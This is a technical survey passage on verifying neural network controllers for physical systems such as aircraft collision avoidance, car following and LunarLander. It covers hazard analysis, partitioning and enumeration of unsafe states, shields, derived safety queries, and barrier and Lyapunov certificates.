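Language models can translate an engineer's sentences into formal specifications. Several projects from 2026 work on this, including *LTLGuard*, which combines small language models with symbolic reasoning. According to *ReasonSTL* (2026), most earlier methods target logics built from true-or-false statements, but realistic requirements for physical systems also contain units, arithmetic, triggering events and colloquial expressions of time.

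A unit error is one way a translation can go wrong without anyone noticing. In degrees, the angle limits for the upside-down lander are about 115 and 229. If a translator copies those numbers into a query that expects radians, the box describes a craft that has turned over at least 18 times. The solver will still return a result, and UNSAT will look like proof that the controller avoids the risk.

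It is therefore sensible to check a specification by running it instead of comparing its text with a model answer. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) does this for TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time. Even in its reference collection, however, less than a third of the specifications (403 of 1,300) have gone through a model checker, a program that explores a system's possible behaviours. The other 897 have been checked only for correct syntax.

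Such tests measure whether the formal text matches the request. Even a perfect translation of the ten ACAS Xu properties into queries would not cover the collisions. A language model can help with completeness only by proposing hazards that nobody asked about.

### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers have faced incomplete lists for much longer than researchers on neural networks, and they use structured methods to make omissions less likely. One of them is STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a destroyed craft, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw up who or what controls the system and go through every command, asking how it could cause a hazard in each of four ways. For LunarLander, part of the result might look like this:

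| How a command can be unsafe | Example | One-step query? |
|---|---|---|
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The main engine fires while the craft is upside down near the ground | Yes |
| The controller fails to give it | The main engine stays off during a fast fall near the ground | Yes, once someone defines "fast" and "near" |
| It comes too early or too late | The main engine starts too late to stop the fall | Only with the stopping curve |
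| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A side engine fires until the craft spins | Partly, because the state includes the rate of turning but not how long the engine has been on |

This is clearly better than writing down whatever comes to mind. For ACAS Xu, the first row would lead an analyst to ask when a turn could cause a collision, which the ten properties hardly address. But the method doesn't supply the numbers, so the analyst might well think of an aircraft turning into an intruder's path without suspecting that it would happen at 114 feet per second, with turns that begin ten miles before the collision.

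STPA also takes a lot of time. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language models do parts of the work and tested them on real analyses by engineers and researchers. They report high accuracy and time savings. However, high accuracy on a task that an engineer has already set up doesn't show that the analysis covers every risk.

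*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an analysis in which the system identified 13 losses and 15 hazards, then worked through 156 possible unsafe commands. All 156 had a linked hazard and a safety constraint. This score is perfect by construction, because the program creates a slot for each combination of controller, command and type of error, then derives a constraint for each slot that applies. The score therefore can't show whether the system missed any losses. When models from five vendors carried out standard STPA, their thoroughness differed by more than a factor of three. The shorter analyses may have left out real hazards, or the longer ones may have included padding, and the counts alone don't show which.

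ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, acknowledges that developers' lists of hazards will be incomplete. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a driver-assistance system misjudges an unusual scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must show that the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable. They can't do this case by case for unknown ones, so they must search for new scenarios, using methods such as road tests and simulation, and argue that the risk from those still undiscovered is low enough. That argument depends on sampling, and a sample without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only under the sampled conditions.

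## Can the whole state space be checked instead of a sample?

The whole state space can be checked if the controller has few state variables. The simplest method cuts the range of every variable into slices, which divides the state space into small boxes called cells, and then runs a verification query on each cell. The cells leave no gaps, so this method also covers the corners that random boxes miss.

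The difficulty is the number of cells. Ten slices per variable make 100 cells for two variables and 10⁸ for eight. At a tenth of a second per query, 10⁸ queries take 116 days. LunarLander has eight variables, but its two leg contacts have only two values each, so it has 4 million cells and would take less than five days. HalfCheetah, with 17 variables, would take over 300 million years. Ten slices are also coarse, and many cells would each contain states in which the controller takes different actions.

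### Small cells only where they are needed

Most cells in such a grid are unnecessary, because a controller usually takes the same action throughout large regions. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, make use of this with adaptive partitioning. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) The procedure is:

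1. Start with one cell that covers the whole state space.
2. Ask a solver which actions the controller can choose somewhere in the cell.
3. If there is only one, record it. The cell is finished.
4. If there are several, split the cell and go back to step 2 for each piece.
5. If a cell with several actions has reached a minimum size, stop splitting it and record all of them.

The toy network from the first section shows the effect. Its state box runs from −1 to 1 in x₁ and from −2 to 2 in x₂. The thrust command z is below −3, a hard push upwards, in one twenty-fourth of the box. Suppose that hard pushes count as one action and all other commands as another, and that each split halves both variables:

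| Round | Cells checked | Only other commands | Only hard pushes | Both possible | Share of the box still mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.7% |

Thirteen checks show that all the hard pushes lie in four small cells near the corner x₁ = −1, x₂ = 2. The network always pushes hard in one of these cells, so hard pushes fill between 1.6 and 6.3 percent of the box (the true figure is 4.2 percent). A uniform grid of cells this small would have needed 64 checks.

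Only the cells on the boundary between two actions keep splitting. In an eight-dimensional space that boundary has seven dimensions, so halving the cell width multiplies the number of mixed cells by about 2⁷ = 128, compared with 2⁸ = 256 for a uniform grid. Adaptive partitioning therefore saves a lot of work but doesn't stop the exponential growth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case adaptive partitioning produces the uniform grid.

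They tested adaptive partitioning on VerticalCAS, a set of open-source networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has four inputs and nine possible advisories. Adaptive partitioning took 2,500 seconds and a refined version took 656, compared with an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid. The refined version first runs the network on the corners of each cell. If the corners give different advisories, it splits the cell without calling the solver, and only along the variables that change the advisory. A cell has 16 corners with four variables but 131,072 with 17, so this shortcut also becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

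### From a map of actions to a limit on collisions

The finished partition shows what the controller does everywhere, but not whether its actions are dangerous, so Katz and colleagues added a probabilistic model of how the two aircraft move. They worked backwards from collisions to calculate an upper limit on the collision probability for each cell. The calculation assumes that the controller takes the worst action it could choose anywhere in the cell, and that for each random outcome the aircraft end up in the worst cell they could reach.

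These assumptions are so pessimistic that the first result was useless. In a simplified version with the intruder's vertical speed fixed, a partition with 340,000 cells gave a limit of 100 percent. The researchers then also split cells whose possible outcomes differed widely in risk, and the limit fell to 2.7 percent with 12 million cells. A uniform grid at the finest resolution would have had 236 million cells.

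For the full problem, the collision probability is at most 6.05 percent from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. Unlike the limits from sampled runs, this limit holds for the worst starting state, but it depends on how the aircraft are modeled, including how often a pilot moves against the advice. The method also exposed a programming error in how the team had generated the controller, an error they say would have been easy to overlook.

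A controller that takes images has far too many inputs for this approach. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, which have 128 pixels even after shrinking. Like Toledo and colleagues, they put a generative model in front of the controller. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's position across the runway, its heading, and two numbers for other visual differences. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway, but only for images that the generative model can produce.

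### Listing every state that leads to an unsafe action

Adaptive partitioning maps every action. Often an engineer only wants to know about the unsafe ones, and the enumeration problem asks for exactly that. Given a controller f, a state box X and an action set Y, the task is to return

Γ = {x in X such that f(x) is in Y}

A verification query only determines whether Γ is empty. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) study how large Γ is. Their exact method runs two queries on each cell, one for an unsafe action and one for a safe action. The whole cell is safe if the first query returns UNSAT, and unsafe if the second does. If both return SAT, the method splits the cell. In a toy example with two inputs rounded to two decimals, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible input pairs (87.7 percent) violate the property.

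They proved that exact counting is #P-complete. The proof matches the violating inputs one to one with the solutions of a logical formula, so anyone who could count the violations quickly could count the solutions quickly too. That would also settle whether a formula has any solution at all, which is already NP-complete. Most theorists believe that counting is harder still, and that even an instant answer to every individual query wouldn't make it fast. (Barceló and colleagues had already reached the same result for networks with yes-or-no inputs.)

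Listing the separate regions of Γ is at least as hard as computing their total size, because the list also gives that size. Accepting a rough answer doesn't always help. A method guaranteed to be right to within a factor of two must distinguish zero from a tiny positive number, which is the original verification query. Testing random states is an easy way to estimate the unsafe share to within a percentage point. But the estimate doesn't show where the unsafe regions are and can miss small ones, so researchers have looked for methods that return an approximate map.

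### PREMAP: provable inner and outer boundaries

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes two approximations of Γ, one that lies inside it and one that contains it. Within each cell, it bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of the state, and each bound gives a straight boundary.

This can be worked out by hand for the toy network. Take the cell with x₁ between −1 and −0.5 and x₂ between 1 and 2, which contains all the hard pushes. The first neuron is always on there. The second can be on or off, and its value lies between 0 and (x₁ + x₂)/3. Substituting these two limits gives

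0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 2 ≤ z ≤ (5x₁ − x₂)/6 − 2

The network certainly pushes hard where the upper bound is below −3, which means x₂ > 5x₁ + 6, and certainly doesn't where the lower bound is −3 or more. The inner region, where it certainly pushes hard, has an area of 0.1. The outer region, where the lower bound is below −3, has an area of 0.375, and the true region has an area of 0.333. Splitting on whether the second neuron is on or off makes the network linear in each case and gives the true region exactly, as two triangles.

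For a larger network, the method keeps splitting on state variables or neurons until the inner region covers enough of Γ. It uses random samples to choose the splits, but the boundaries don't depend on them and are always correct. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) describes a successor, PREMAP2, which can also weight states by how likely they are, so that a region's size reflects how often the controller would encounter it.

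### ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe: sampling inside cells

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the solver with random sampling. Its method, ε-ProVe, runs the controller on n random states in each cell. It lists the cell as safe if all n states are safe and as unsafe if all n are unsafe. Otherwise it splits the cell and tests the parts the same way, down to a minimum width ε.

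The guarantee is the earlier bound for a clean record, applied to random states in one cell. If less than a share R of the cell is safe, n random states are all safe with probability below Rⁿ, and setting this equal to δ gives

n = ln δ / ln R

For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, this is 1,379 samples. If all of them are safe, then with 99.9 percent confidence, at least 99.5 percent of the cell is safe.

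A map has many cells, and all the statements should hold together. With m cells and independent samples, they do so with probability at least (1 − Rⁿ)ᵐ. For an overall confidence α, this requires

n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R

With 10,000 cells and 99.9 percent overall confidence, n rises only to 3,216, and the experiments used 3,500. The theorem counts only the cells in the finished lists. Strictly, m should include every cell the program tests, since each test is another chance for a cell to pass by luck. But 3,500 samples are enough for about 42,000 tests, which probably covers the examples in the paper.

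ε-ProVe is also guaranteed to find a minimum share of the safe area. If the safe area can be divided into boxes at least k times as wide as the smallest cell, that share is ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ, where d is the number of variables. It can miss the rest because fitting a box to a grid can lose up to one cell width at each end. With eight variables, k = 10 guarantees only 17 percent, while k = 100 guarantees 85 percent.

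In practice it does much better than that on small networks. For a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe found in 0.4 seconds that 78.5 percent of the box was safe. The exact count took 234 minutes and gave 79.1 percent.

ε-ProVe can produce thousands of cells, which makes the map hard to read. RF-ProVe, from Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, aims for fewer and larger boxes. It labels 20,000 random states by whether the controller takes the action in question, and trains many shallow decision trees on them. Each leaf of a tree is a box. The method keeps the leaves that contain only states with that action, draws new samples inside them, and discards any box where a new sample shows a different action. Without the new samples, the LunarLander map had 190 boxes and an error of 3.5 percent. With them, it had 42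 boxes and an error of 0.3 percent.

RF-ProVe takes 1,379 samples per box and doesn't correct for the number of boxes, so its 99.9 percent confidence applies to each box separately. With 1,024 boxes, the chance that at least one falls short of 99.5 percent could be as high as 64 percent. But the measured errors were below the permitted 0.5 percent.

### How the methods compare

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares them on several tasks. The table also includes region counts from the original RF-ProVe paper. VCAS refers to the VerticalCAS networks, and in Dubins rejoin, one aircraft has to join another in formation. Coverage is the share of Γ that the method found. Error is the share of the returned area that lies outside Γ.

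| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
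| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The methods aimed for 90 percent coverage on VCAS and Dubins rejoin and 75 percent on LunarLander, so similar coverage figures mostly mean that they reached the target. Only RF-ProVe reached it on Dubins rejoin, where ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. The exact method took over 20,000 times as long as RF-ProVe on VCAS and can't handle the networks for the other tasks.

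If Γ is the set of unsafe states, a map with 90 percent coverage misses a tenth of them, and an engineer who trusts everything outside the map will trust those states too. It is safer to list the states where the controller behaves well and treat everything else as suspect, since a good state missing from that list only causes extra caution. PREMAP's outer approximation is also safe to use this way, because it contains every unsafe state.

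The survey calls the mapped states unsafe, but the original experiments didn't use dangerous actions. The LunarLander property covers falling states in which the second of the four actions scores highest. In Gymnasium's order, that action fires the left engine, which is often correct. The comparison therefore measures how well the methods map the states where a controller prefers a given action, not how dangerous the controllers are.

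### What is in a cell without a proof?

A cell without a proof may contain a real failure, or the method's bounds may be too loose. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each happens. It verifies decision trees together with the physics. The method splits a set of start states along the boundaries of the tree's leaves, so that each piece has a single action. It then moves each piece forward by one time step and repeats. The new sets sometimes include slightly more states than the system can reach, so a proof is reliable, but the method may fail to find one even when there is no real failure.

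König and colleagues tested six controllers on a task in which a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley within 200 steps. They divided the start positions into 1,024 regions and checked each region for each controller. Of the 6,144 checks, 2,737 produced no proof. They simulated 1,024 runs for each of these cases, and in 2,698 of them (98.6 percent) at least one run missed the goal, so loose bounds can explain at most 39 of the missing proofs.

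So on this task, a region without a proof almost always contains a real failure. One failed run out of 1,024 was enough to count, so not every start in the region necessarily fails. The task is also favourable, because it has only two state variables, the car always starts at rest, and each region covers a thousandth of the possible positions. On CartPole, which has four variables, loose bounds mattered more. König and colleagues took the part of the start region that led to the first apparent violation and cut it into 16 pieces. In 16 of 21 cases, every piece then passed the step at which the violation had seemed to occur. An unproved region is best examined more closely, by splitting it further or simulating runs from it.

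Such a search can find very rare failures. One CartPole tree had a nearly perfect average score but failed verification, and in simulation 12 of 100 million random starts did end in failure within 200 steps. A tester would need about 25 million random runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such failure.

VESPA also retrains the controller from states that lead to the unproved regions. On the valley task, this produced a controller with a proof for every permitted start in 53 of 60 attempts, compared with 46 of 60 when retraining used ordinary start states. On CartPole, no attempt produced a proof for all 200 steps, and the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 attempts. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks used as safety certificates. An approximate list of unsafe regions guides training, but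 a formal verifier still has to provide the final proof.

### Using the map while the controller runs

Engineers can also leave the controller as it is and use a shield to guard it in the regions where they have no proof. A shield is a program that checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any action that breaks a stated rule. Shields can slow the system down considerably. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) found in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a shield made each run of Particle World, a simple navigation task, 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed at most 11 percent of the actions.

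They switch the shield off wherever the controller is provably safe. They first use ε-ProVe to divide the state space into cells that look safe and cells that don't. Marabou then checks the cells that look safe, and any cell where it finds a violation is moved to the second set. This leaves about 60,000 unproved cells in Particle World. Searching that many cells for the current state would itself take time, so the method merges neighbouring cells into larger groups. These groups can include some safe states, which only means the shield is on more often than necessary.

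The Particle World shield was then active for 29 to 45 percent of the steps. For one controller, the slowdown fell from a factor of 40 to a factor of 14. Preparing the map took about two hours per controller on a computing cluster, nearly all of it spent on the proofs.

The controllers needed guarding. All five had completed 100 test runs without a collision, but the solver found unsafe states for each. These results are compatible because 100 collision-free runs only rule out collision rates above about 3 percent. In a separate measurement without the shield, collision rates were between 0.2 and 0.6 percent.

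For a second task, in which a robot navigates without a map, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proofs to save time. The shield was active for as little as 1.3 percent of the steps, but the guarantee is weaker because ε-ProVe allows a small part of each "safe" cell to be unsafe, and the shield is off in those unsafe states.

### Someone still has to declare what is unsafe

With these methods, nobody has to guess which states to check, but someone still has to define what to look for. Sydney Katz and her co-workers could map all nine advisories without calling any of them unsafe, but they needed a definition of a collision and a model of flight to find any danger. Corsi and colleagues encoded 1,000 logical formulas for each task, and they list having to write such requirements as a limitation of their approach. In the LunarLander comparison, the methods found most of the falling states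 in which the controller fires its left engine. Smaller cells would make that map more complete, but they wouldn't show when firing the engine is a mistake.

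## Can the right queries be derived from a model of the system?

For some systems, engineers can derive a single query from equations for how the system moves and a control rule that has been proved safe. An UNSAT answer rules out every collision that the equations describe, however long the system runs. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) calls this method VerSAILLE. The query checks one decision of the controller, and the rule's safety proof accounts for what happens afterwards.

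### A safe rule for following a car

Their main example is a car that follows another on a straight lane, with the front car driving at constant speed. The controller receives the gap p and the closing speed w, which is how fast the gap shrinks. At least every 0.1 seconds it chooses a braking strength b between −100 and 100, where negative values speed the car up. (The example has no units. In metres and seconds, full braking would be about ten times as strong as gravity, so the numbers don't describe a real car.)

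At full braking, the car needs a distance of w²/200 to slow down to the front car's speed. The method builds on this in three steps:

- The control envelope is a rule that permits a range of actions in each state. Here it always permits full braking. It permits any other action only if full braking could still prevent a collision 0.1 seconds later.
- The invariant is the set of states with p > 0 and p ≥ w²/200, where the gap is at least the braking distance.
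- The monitor is a formula that determines whether one action in one state obeys the envelope. For any action except full braking, it requires

p − 0.1w + 0.005b > (w − 0.1b)²/200

The left side is the gap after 0.1 seconds, and the right side is the braking distance at the new speed. A further condition rules out a collision during the 0.1 seconds.

Teuber and colleagues proved the envelope safe with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with differential equations. A method called ModelPlex then derives the monitor from the envelope. The resulting query is:

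Is there a state x in the invariant where the action f(x) breaks the monitor?

Here are some states in the invariant, with possible actions:

| Gap | Closing speed | Braking | Gap after 0.1 s | Braking distance after 0.1 s | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 100 | 3.0 | 1.125 | obeyed |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | 2.65 | 2.42 | obeyed |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 2.6 | 2.645 | broken |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.125 | broken |
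| 20 | 25 | −100 | 17 | 6.125 | obeyed |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 14 | 18 | broken |

At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, the controller has to brake harder than 21.6. Coasting wouldn't cause a collision within the next 0.1 seconds, but afterwards even full braking would come too late. At a gap of 20 and the same speed, the controller may accelerate as hard as it can. At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 35, the braking distance is 6.125, so no action can prevent a collision, and the invariant therefore excludes such states.

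Nobody has to guess boxes or action sets, since the formula gives the forbidden actions for every state.

### Why UNSAT rules out a collision at any time

The argument is an induction over the controller's decisions:

1. The car starts in the invariant.
2. Because the query is UNSAT, the controller's action there obeys the monitor.
3. By the proof of the envelope, such an action causes no collision before the next decision and keeps the car in the invariant.
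4. Steps 2 and 3 therefore apply to the next decision as well, and to every later one.

This also covers dangers that build up over many decisions, like the 54 right turns that took an aircraft into an intruder's path. If a run starts in the invariant and ends in a collision, it must leave the invariant at some point, and the decision that made it leave violates the monitor's condition.

A SAT answer is weaker because the controller may never reach the witness state, and because an envelope can forbid actions that are safe. Engineers can simulate runs from the witness state to find out whether it matters.

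The UNSAT answer has limits too. Teuber and colleagues checked gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200 in either direction. The proof applies only to runs that stay within these ranges, and it rules out only collisions with the front car. The query doesn't check whether the car makes progress, so a controller that always brakes fully passes.

### How Mosaic handles curved boundaries

The squared speed makes the boundary of the invariant a parabola, and the monitor contains squares as well. Most solvers for neural networks accept only linear constraints. The monitor also combines several cases with "and" and "or", which these solvers don't accept in arbitrary form. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second method, Mosaic, which works in four stages:

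1. It encloses each curve between straight pieces. For closing speeds up to 50, for example, any gap of at least 12.5 certainly exceeds the braking distance. For speeds from 50 to 100, any gap of at least 50 does, and any gap below 12.5 certainly doesn't.
2. It divides the state space into pieces that don't overlap and collects all the forbidden outputs for each piece. The solver then has to analyse each piece only once.
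3. An ordinary solver searches each piece for violations. It returns them as counterexample regions, in each of which the network reduces to one linear formula.
4. An exact solver checks each region against the original curves and discards false alarms. Because the network is linear there, this check involves only the network's inputs (two for the car) and none of its neurons.

For ReLU networks and polynomial constraints, the method finds a violation if and only if one exists. For one of the aircraft networks below, the formula allows up to 39 trillion combinations of linear constraints, which Mosaic's second stage reduced to about 19,000 queries.

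### What the derived queries found

Mosaic took 87 seconds to find that the larger of two car-following networks, which had four layers of 64 neurons, was unsafe. The network chose forbidden actions on about 3 percent of its inputs. The car crashed in a simulation that passed through one region of these inputs, near a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25. On the same query, six general-purpose solvers ran out of memory, reached a 12-hour limit or returned "unknown".

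Teuber and colleagues then retrained the network, starting about 13 percent of the training runs in the counterexample regions. After two rounds, violations remained only at gaps below 0.08 and very low relative speeds, where an emergency brake can take over. Proving the network safe in the remaining states took 124 seconds.

A second example, an airship avoiding obstacles in gusty wind, shows how random testing can mislead. The trained controller flew 30,000 steps without a crash. Verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the state space, including 72 regions with confirmed counterexamples. The test had drawn the gusts uniformly at random, which almost never produced the sequences that make the airship crash.

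The largest study concerned VerticalCAS, the aircraft system from the previous section that advises pilots to climb or descend. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope from earlier work on collision avoidance by Jeannin and co-workers. The networks had 270 neurons each, and the query covered every intruder in level flight within 8,000 feet of altitude, from 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft meet:

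| Previous advisory | Answer | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | UNSAT | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | UNSAT | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | SAT | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | SAT | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | SAT | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | SAT | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | SAT | 5,259 | 3.66 |
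| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | SAT | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb and then reverses its advice, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. The regions vary in size, so their number doesn't show how much of the state space is unsafe. But the list of regions is complete for level flight, which makes it useful for retraining or for deciding when a backup system should take over.

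The two UNSAT answers do not cover every situation. The analysis excluded the advisory "clear of conflict", so a collision after that advisory remains possible. For intruders that climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two cases as well.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A person who understood braking distances supplied the car's envelope. When nobody knows a formula for a system's envelope, researchers can train a neural network to supply one.

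A barrier function h assigns a number to every state, and the states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the invariant. Suppose the state changes at the rate F(x) + G(x)u when the controller chooses the action u. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, state the conditions. With a constant α > 0, they are:

- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x.
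- For every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some permitted action u satisfies ∇h(x)·(F(x) + G(x)u) + αh(x) ≥ 0.

The first part of the sum is the rate at which h changes. On the boundary, where h is zero, the condition requires an action that doesn't make h fall. Inside, h may fall, but the maximum rate of fall shrinks as h approaches zero.

For the car, h = p − w²/200 works. Its rate of change is −w + wb/100, because the gap shrinks at rate w and braking reduces the stopping distance at rate wb/100. Full braking makes the rate zero, so a suitable action always exists. At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, h is 1.875. If α is 10, the condition becomes −25 + 0.25b + 18.75 ≥ 0, so the car must brake with a strength of at least 25. This is close to the monitor's 21.6, although the barrier condition assumes that the controller adjusts its action continuously rather than every 0.1 seconds.

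The second condition shows only that a safe action exists. To verify a particular controller, engineers have to replace u with f(x) and check that the inequality still holds. They can also use the barrier function as a filter while the system runs. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on a drug-delivery system, such a filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step.

A Lyapunov function V additionally shows that the system reaches its target. It has to be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falling along every run:

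∇V(x)·(F(x) + G(x)f(x)) < 0

If these conditions hold throughout a region, any set of the form V(x) ≤ c inside that region is an invariant, and every run that starts in the set approaches the target.

Training produces only a candidate for h or V. The candidate becomes a certificate once a solver proves the conditions for every state. Vertovec and colleagues identify this proof step as the bottleneck. The solver must handle the network, its gradient and the physics together. Their method bounds all three with linear functions on small pieces of the state space and splits a piece when the bounds are too loose, as branch and bound does for ordinary queries.

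Formal verification is still much harder for systems with more state variables. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports proofs 40 to 10,000 times faster than the older solver dReal on systems with two variables, but verification remained difficult on three systems with six. The training method also produced a safe region for a quadrotor with 12 variables, where earlier methods had produced none, but this region is estimated rather than proven.

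*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) compares three verification methods on six systems. For a simplified quadrotor with six variables, individual checks took from a fraction of a second to more than six hours. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) lists both verification and generating training data as obstacles for systems with many variables. Networks can be fairly large if the system is small. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) used 512 neurons for each Lyapunov function, and a solver confirmed an inner part of the region estimated during training.

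### What closed-loop tools can prove without a certificate

An engineer who has the system's equations but no envelope or certificate can compute which states the closed loop can reach over time from a set of initial states, as VESPA does for decision trees. The computed sets are usually slightly too large, and the excess can grow from step to step. The resulting proof covers only the chosen initial states and a fixed length of time.

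Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of the annual competition for such tools. Four tools took part, and these are some of the results:

| Task | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 6 | 5 s | All four tools found a proof, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Driving around an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 6 s | CORA needed 412 s, CROWN-Reach 135 s |
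| The same task, robust training | 4 | 6 s | CORA needed 2.3 s, CROWN-Reach 22 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | CORA needed 33 s, CROWN-Reach 58 minutes |
| Pole balancing | 4 | 10 s | CORA found a proof for a smaller set of initial states |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool found a proof for all initial states |

Twelve state variables are therefore sometimes manageable. But the quadrotor's initial states differed only slightly in position and velocity, and not at all in angle. For pole balancing, CORA reduced the initial set to 40 percent of its width in each of four dimensions, which left 2.6 percent of its volume. The docking task is difficult because the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, which gives the safe set a curved boundary.

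The results for driving around an obstacle show that training affects how hard a controller is to verify. Both networks are the same size, but CORA was about 180 times faster on the one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

In the tests by Akinwande and colleagues, CORA reached no conclusion on the quadrotor. They used discrete steps instead of continuous motion, and they note that performance in one setting doesn't necessarily carry over to the other. Their own tool is much faster on some discrete problems. It completed a proof for a small wheeled vehicle in 79 seconds, while two earlier tools of a similar type took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds.

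Progress on the competition's tasks has slowed. Sasaki and colleagues reused the 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the set of solved cases barely changed, although JuliaReach became much faster on several. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons.

An invariant avoids the growing error because the solver has to check only one decision. Teuber and colleagues compared VerSAILLE with four closed-loop tools from the 2022 competition on the retrained car-following network. The only tool that succeeded, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, starting from 0.009 percent of the states. VerSAILLE had taken 124 seconds to prove safety for all the states over unlimited time. The comparison is biased towards VerSAILLE because it leaves out the work of finding and proving the envelope, but engineers do that work only once and can reuse the result after every retraining.

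### What if the model is wrong?

The proof applies to the equations, and a real system may behave differently. In the car-following model, the front car never brakes. Suppose the gap is 5, the closing speed is 25, and the front car brakes with a strength of 50. Full braking by the following car then reduces the closing speed only half as fast as the model predicts, so the following car needs a gap of 6.25 and crashes even though it obeys the monitor.

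One remedy is a more cautious model. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved a safety envelope for highway driving that allows the other car to brake or accelerate at any time within its physical limits. It also allows the controlled car's braking power and reaction time to vary within known bounds. The envelope's rule compares where the two cars would stop if both braked.

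They trained a network in a standard highway simulator and ran the derived query on it. The solver returned 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. Simulations that started in these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the front car braked hard. Hard braking was rare during training because the simulated drivers seldom do it.

A second network, trained with frequent emergency braking, completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. By the formula for a clean record, its crash rate under those test conditions was at most 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The solver still found 11,059 regions, and simulations started from them produced 8,713 crashes when the front car braked hard.

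The work also exposed disagreements between the model and the simulator. In the simulator's default setting, the "brake" action lowers a target speed, so a car driving at 10 speeds up even when its target drops from 20 to 15. Prebet and colleagues therefore changed the setting before training their own networks. Their proof rules out crashes in which the car has made an emergency stop, but they later found up to 181 of these in simulation. The simulator had caused them by calculating motion in steps that were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps.

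Engineers can also use the monitor as a shield while the car is driving. When the front car braked hard, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs that started in the invariant, but it never crashed with the monitor. A similar check can detect when the surroundings stop behaving as the model predicts. In this simulator, that check would have found a mismatch in most states, so Prebet and colleagues relaxed it to test only whether the car was still in the invariant.

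### What if nobody has a model or an envelope?

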